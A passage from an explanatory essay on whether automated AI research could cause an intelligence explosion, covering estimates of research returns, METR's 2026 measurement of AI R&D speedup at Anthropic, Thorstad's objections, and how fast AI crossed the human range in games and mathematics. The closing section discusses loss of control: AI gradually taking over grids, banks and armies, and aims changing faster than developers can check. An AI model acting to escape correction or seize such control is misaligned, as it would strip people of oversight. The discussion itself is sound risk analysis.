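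Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). After allowing for the limited computing power available for experiments, they concluded that a reasonable range for r today is 0.5 to 2. The two ends of that range lead to very different futures, even if the first doubling takes a year in both:

- **r = 2.** Each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last, at twice the speed, so it takes 0.71 times as long. The doublings take 12 months, 8.5 months, 6 months and so on. Seven of them, a 128-fold improvement, take a little over three years.
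- **r = 0.5.** Each doubling needs four times as much research at twice the speed, so it takes twice as long. The doublings take 1 year, 2 years, 4 years and so on, and seven of them take 127 years.

Even in the slow case, software doubles in quality six times in 63 years, a 64-fold improvement. If AI took over its own research by 2037, this would happen by 2100. The threshold at r = 1 therefore matters less for step 4, which compares AI with the people of 2016, than for premise 5, that people have not advanced comparably. If people start level with the AI and improve by 5 percent a year, the AI would be only about 3 times as capable as people after a 64-fold improvement over 63 years, but about 110 times as capable after a 128-fold improvement in three years. Both figures assume that ability grows in proportion to software quality, which may exaggerate the AI's lead.

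The evidence about r comes mostly from how much computing power programs need to reach a given result. Davidson and his co-authors cite Epoch AI's estimates that r is about 1.4 for training image recognition programs, 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimization) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. Davidson and Thomas Houlden adjusted such estimates to count new abilities as well as reductions in the computing power needed, and estimated r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, seven doublings would take about five years.

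Davidson and colleagues estimate a chance of about 50 percent that software improvements alone would accelerate, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. For hardware improvements, their estimate is about 65 percent if AI only designs better chips and about 80 percent if AI and robots also build them. For all three feedback loops together, it is about 90 percent. However, a loop that includes factories may start much more slowly than one that needs only new code, so people would have longer to respond.

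These percentages are rough judgments from a self-described rough research note. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the estimates of r depend on weak data and badly specified models. It reports some evidence that r is above 1 but calls this highly uncertain, and recommends targeted experiments.

Experiments could also test whether more AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that in its model, an explosion requires researchers and computing power to be good substitutes for each other. A thousand extra AI researchers might design experiments so well that they need to run far fewer. Or they might spend most of their time waiting for the same computers, in which case better software would do little to speed up research.

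### Measurements at Anthropic in 2026

The most detailed measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The researchers estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

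METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speedup to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was therefore making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. They add that speeding up all progress by 1.7 times takes much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power.

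Estimates of the speedup depend on how the benchmarks are analyzed. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI does best. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

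Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis of individual bottlenecks was also redacted.

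Still, this is better evidence than earlier estimates based on what employees believed. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on a survey of its staff, because the sample was small, the questions were poorly framed, and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR's researchers also had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so they were probably not just confirming what they already thought. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

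A speedup of 1.7 would become an intelligence explosion only if it kept growing. If it stayed constant, the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 would produce roughly 126 years' worth of progress at the old pace. One version of Lifland and colleagues' model assumes that the speedup from AI was 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. That would be rapid growth, but two estimates six months apart are too few to establish a trend. They also don't measure r, since people were still doing part of the research.

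The result also fits Owen and Bye's finding that AI could not match a recent human invention in AI training. AI can save researchers a lot of time by writing code and running experiments, even if people still supply most of the new ideas.

### Objections to an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the idea of an intelligence explosion assumes implausibly fast growth. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) begins with how extreme the usual models are. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. In a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, it doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad argues that a claim of such fast growth needs very strong evidence.

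Bostrom assumes in his model that AI becomes easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. As evidence, he cites the history of computing, in which capacity doubled about every 18 months, supposedly with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that research productivity fell, so the effort was far from constant. He also denies that computing capacity measures intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

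Chalmers defends his proportionality thesis, that design ability keeps pace with intelligence, by arguing that the small difference between Turing and an average person was enough to separate designing a computer from designing "nothing of importance". Thorstad answers that this example comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. This is a good criticism, because one early success does not show that design ability will keep pace with intelligence through dozens of generations of AI.

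Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power usually produces only linear gains in performance. His examples include chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The chess and Go examples are less convincing because ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Whether AI's ability is growing linearly or exponentially therefore depends partly on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

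Thorstad's point that good ideas become harder to find applies to AI researchers as much as to human ones, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. But r already includes this effect, since it measures whether better AI speeds up research by more than the harder remaining problems slow it down. Thorstad gives reasons to expect r to fall eventually, and Davidson and colleagues agree that it will, but they disagree with him about how far AI can progress before then.

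Both sides use the growth of the human population as an example. Davidson and colleagues note that it doubled five times between the year 0 and 2000, and that the doublings took 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could grow more food and invent better ways of farming. Thorstad cites a model from 1960 that extended this kind of growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and demographers expected the population to level off at around 11 billion. The example supports both sides, since growth accelerated for a very long time and then stopped accelerating well before the population reached any physical limit.

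Another reason to expect gradual change is that machines have long helped to build better machines, and progress has been fairly steady rather than explosive. Engineers have used computers to design chips for decades, and programmers rely on software to translate and test their code. If AI is simply the next such tool, progress may continue in much the same way.

How much AI speeds up research depends on how much of the work people still do. If people do half of it at their old speed and machines do the rest almost instantly, research goes twice as fast. If people do a tenth, it goes ten times as fast, and if they do a hundredth, a hundred times. Automating most of the last tenth can therefore speed up research much more than automating the first half. This could explain why earlier tools never led to explosive progress even though AI still might. But the last tenth may also be the hardest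 to automate, especially if it consists of judging which ideas are worth pursuing.

Thorstad uses the same arithmetic to argue that a single bottleneck can stop an explosion. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. That would rule out infinite growth in 18 months, but a tenfold speedup would still compress 70 years of research into seven. Even without an explosion, people would have much less time to adapt than in the table's slowest case.

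### How long AI took to cross the human range

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that AI would pass quickly from the level of an average person to that of Einstein. He reasons that human brains differ far less from each other than from the brains of mice or chimpanzees, so the gap in intelligence between any two people should be tiny. Discussing this argument on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander writes that if AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might match an average person on January 1, 2040 and Einstein the next day.

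Alexander found this convincing until he saw Katja Grace's data on how programs had improved. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best, and Go programs took about twenty. In 1997, the best Go program needed an 11-stone head start to beat an 11-year-old child. Most of that improvement in Go was gradual, but the last part was fast. As of September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol six months later, in March 2016.

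Alexander considers several explanations for the slow progress. Harmful mutations might make people vary widely in ability even though their brains have the same design. Programs might be superhuman at some parts of a task and poor at others, so their overall performance stays within the human range for a long time. Or the human range might be enormous. This last explanation is only partly reassuring, because evolution produced human intelligence quickly, which suggests intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design works.

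Progress in competition mathematics was much faster. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a test of 12,500 competition problems. The best language models scored about 7 percent. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40 percent, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90 percent. In 2022, Google's Minerva model passed the student with 50 percent, and in 2024, OpenAI's o1 passed the medalist with about 95 percent on a sample of the problems. AI went from passing the student to passing the medalist in a little over two years.

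Two people don't represent humanity well, and the models may have seen some of the problems in training. The Olympiad itself is a better test because its problems are new each year. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal.

The time AI takes to go far beyond the human range has varied even more than the time it takes to cross it. In chess, people could still improve the play of engines in 2014, 17 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. In Go, AlphaGo lost one game to Lee, and less than two years later AlphaGo Zero beat that version 100–0. In mathematics, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 16 months after the Olympiad gold medals, although Alpöge guided Claude for part of the way.

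The recent cases are more relevant than chess because their methods are closer to those of today's AI. Early chess programs mostly searched through possible moves, whereas AlphaGo learned which moves were worth considering. Companies also spend far more on AI than anyone spent on chess. But mathematics and Go both have results that a computer can check. Self-driving cars, another of Alexander's examples, were for years better than the worst drivers and worse than the best. Work such as choosing a research direction may be more like driving than like Go. If so, AI could go far beyond people in some fields while staying within the human range for decades in others.

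### Why a slow transition might still go wrong

A slow transition gives people more chances to correct mistakes. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, METR published its investigation in August, and California sued OpenAI in November. If people need about six months to learn from an accident and change their rules, a two-year transition allows four rounds of correction, and a 70-year transition allows 140. In a slow transition, people could also fix each problem while the AI involved was still close to human level.

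But people do not always use the time they have. Climate change is slow, and emissions kept rising for decades while scientists warned about it. With AI, delay could make the problem harder, because people may spend the time handing over work and authority to it. After 70 years of gradual disempowerment, an AI that leads by only 3.3 to 1 might run the power grid, the banks and most of the army, while one that gained a lead of 91 to 1 in two years might still depend on people for electricity.

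A fast transition does not make loss of control certain. An AI that accepts correction would still accept it after improving a hundredfold, if the improvement did not change its aims. But developers would have very little time to check whether its aims had changed.
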